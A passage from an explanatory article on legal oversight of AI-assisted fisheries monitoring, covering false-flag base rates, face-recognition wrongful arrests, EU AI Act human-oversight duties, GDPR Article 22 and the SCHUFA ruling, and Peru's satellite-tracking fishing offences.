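Searching a large collection also produces many false leads, even with an accurate system. Skylight detects about 290,000 vessels a week, according to Grist. If nearly all of them behave lawfully and a rule for suspicious behaviour wrongly flags one lawful vessel in a thousand, the rule would produce about 290 false flags a week. If it also flagged 29 real offenders, ten of every 11 flags would be wrong. These rates are invented, but they show why a flag from a worldwide search deserves less confidence than the same flag on a vessel that officers already had reason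 to suspect.

Fisheries agencies have some advantages over police who use face recognition. A working VMS transponder identifies a registered vessel, whereas a face recognition system only finds someone who looks similar. Most errors about a tracked vessel are therefore likely to be about what it was doing, not which vessel it was. The immediate harm is also usually smaller, since a boarding may delay a crew for hours, while Lipps spent months in jail after a false arrest.

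These cases show how a safeguard fails, but not how often. CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition* reports over a dozen wrongful arrests linked to the technology in recent years, and Attack of the Fanboy quotes a count of at least 16. Nobody has published the number of arrests that followed face matches. Sixteen wrongful arrests would be an error rate of 1 per cent if there were 1,600 such arrests, and 0.01 per cent if there were 160,000. The true number of wrongful arrests is probably higher than the known number, because police sometimes avoid recording that they used the technology, according to a lawyer at the American Civil Liberties Union.

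The Coiba case is also a poor guide to frequency. It became well known because it was Panama's largest operation of its kind, and the files would not have reached the public without CIAM's requests. Smaller cases in which a patrol found nothing may have left no public record.

### Oversight under the EU AI Act

Police policies told officers to treat a face match as a lead, but did not require the software to help them do so. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act gives providers part of the responsibility for human oversight. They must design systems that the Act classes as high-risk so that people can oversee them effectively during use.

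Under Article 14, the people overseeing the system must be able to understand what it can and cannot do, interpret its output correctly, and remain aware of automation bias. They must also be able to disregard or reverse an output, and to stop the system safely. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

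A stop button would add little to a monitoring agent, since an officer can always close the chat. The ability to disregard an answer matters more, and an agency can undermine it by making officers justify rejecting an alert but not accepting one. Article 14 requires that oversight be possible, but people may still miss errors, as they often did in experiments.

The Act goes further for remote biometric identification, such as matching a face from a camera to a database. Under Article 14(5), nobody may act on an identification until at least two competent people have separately verified it. But EU or national lawmakers can waive this requirement for policing, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate. For searches made after the event, Article 26 also bars police from making a decision with an adverse legal effect on someone based on such a match alone. This rule is close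 to Judge Meredith's reading of the US Constitution.

Two reviewers might have helped Osorio, if he really looked so unlike the suspect. They would probably have helped Dillon less, because his resemblance to the suspect in his case also misled a witness. The two-person rule covers biometric identification, so it would not apply to a radar image of a hull or an AIS identity. An agency could still choose to follow it before boarding a ship.

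None of these duties for high-risk systems applies yet. They were due to start in August 2026 for most uses on the Act's high-risk list, but an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed them. The new dates, which the National Law Review reported that month, are 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, including policing, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that EU safety laws already regulate.

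### When a score counts as a decision

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, already applies. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that a contract requires, that a law authorises with suitable safeguards, or that the person has explicitly agreed to.

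On 7 December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice limited an argument that the word "solely" seems to allow. A company could let software produce a score, have an employee approve the result, and argue that a person decided. The case, C-634/21, concerned SCHUFA, a German credit agency.

A bank refused a woman a loan after receiving her score from SCHUFA, a credit agency. The score estimated how likely she was to repay. She asked SCHUFA to explain the score and delete some of her data. SCHUFA described its method in general terms but would not reveal how it weighted the information. It argued that its clients, not SCHUFA, made the decisions.

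The court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on the score. Otherwise, SCHUFA could have denied making any decision, and the bank could not have explained a calculation it had never seen, so the woman could have been left without an explanation from either. The German court that referred the case had observed that a poor score led to a refusal almost every time. The judgment does not set a percentage above which reliance becomes strong.

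Ai2's position on patrols resembles SCHUFA's on loans. Ai2 supplies information, leaves decisions to people, and bars Shippy from making legal determinations. After the SCHUFA judgment, that division of labour doesn't settle who has decided. If an agency suspended the licences of nine in ten captains whom a system ranked as high-risk, and hardly any others, a court could treat the ranking as the decision, whatever the help page says about human judgement.

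The test could also miss harmful influence. In Gaudeul and colleagues' hiring and lending experiment, the biased model changed which applicants succeeded, but the professionals probably followed it too loosely for a court to find that they drew strongly on it.

### Whether these rules cover a fisheries agent

The AI Act's list of high-risk uses does not mention fisheries, but its law enforcement section includes systems that help authorities judge the reliability of evidence in criminal cases or profile people while investigating crimes. Whether the list covers a monitoring agent therefore depends on who uses the agent and for what. No court appears to have ruled on such an agent, so the table gives the most likely reading.

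| User and request | AI Act's high-risk duties, once they apply | Rule on automated decisions |
|---|---|---|
| An EU inspectorate with only administrative powers asks which vessels were in a reserve | Probably not | A factual list alone is not a decision |
| The same inspectorate suspends licences by following a ranking of captains | Probably not | GDPR Article 22, if it draws strongly on the ranking |
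| An EU coast guard with criminal powers profiles captains to find suspects | Yes | The EU's separate directive on police data |
| An EU prosecutor asks whether a track is reliable evidence of a crime | Yes | Only if the output in effect decides the case |
| A Panamanian agency makes any of these requests for use in Panama | Generally not | Generally not |

The entries for the inspectorate rely partly on an analogy with tax and customs authorities. Under the Act's preamble, systems intended for use by those authorities in administrative proceedings should not count as high-risk policing systems. An inspectorate that only issues administrative fines looks similar, but the preamble does not mention fisheries. In Panama, the same voyages led to both administrative and criminal proceedings. An EU agency in that position could ask a question for an administrative case and later use the answer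 in a criminal one.

The provider's stated purpose also matters, because the Act classifies systems by their intended purpose. If Ai2 offered Shippy in the EU only for finding and summarising records, it could argue that the agent was not high-risk. An agency that then used Shippy to profile suspects could take on the provider's legal duties itself. Few agencies would expect that typing a new kind of question into a chat window could have this effect.

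Article 22 protects people, not companies or ships, so it covers a ranking of vessels only if the ranking relates to identifiable people such as a captain or an individual owner. A licence suspension clearly has legal effects. It is arguable whether a boarding is significant enough for Article 22 to apply, and the answer may depend on how long the boarding lasts and whether the crew loses its catch. A separate EU directive uses similar terms to restrict fully automated decisions in criminal investigations, but the court in SCHUFA did not decide whether its broad reading of Article 22 also applies to that directive.

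Peru takes almost the opposite approach and defines the offence by the tracking data. Its fishing regulations penalise a vessel if the state's satellite tracking system shows it moving in a closed area for more than an hour, on a changing course and at less than two knots or another speed set by law. Ministerio de la Producción's *Resolución Consejo de Apelación de Sanciones RCONAS N° 00056-2025-PRODUCE/CONAS-UT* (2025), an appeal decision, shows how this rule works.

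The Camino de Jesús moved at two knots or less, on a changing course, within five miles of the coast from 03:49 to 04:58 on 15 September 2021. Its owners objected that it had landed no fish that day and that the authorities had allowed no margin of error in the satellite data. The appeal council upheld the fine, replying that the offence does not require a catch and that the regulations accept the tracking reports as evidence. Officials had calculated the fine from the capacity of the vessel's hold because nobody could verify a catch.

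Uncertainty about the catch lowered several fines in Panama, whereas Peru's rules replaced the missing catch with a standard figure. The standard figure makes enforcement far easier for a small agency, but it shifts the risk of error to the crew. The slow period exceeded the one-hour limit by only nine minutes, and the council did not state how precise the measurements were.

A monitoring agent could detect Peru's offence with little more than a database query that filters by speed, course, place and duration. It would need the right local rule, since the limit for small-scale vessels is four knots near the coast of Tumbes, in the north. It could also report the time between position readings, which the owners would need to challenge a nine-minute margin. Other parts of the case were not in the tracking data, such as the owners' claim that they had not been properly notified. The council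 had to decide whether a letter counted as delivered when a nephew had signed for it.
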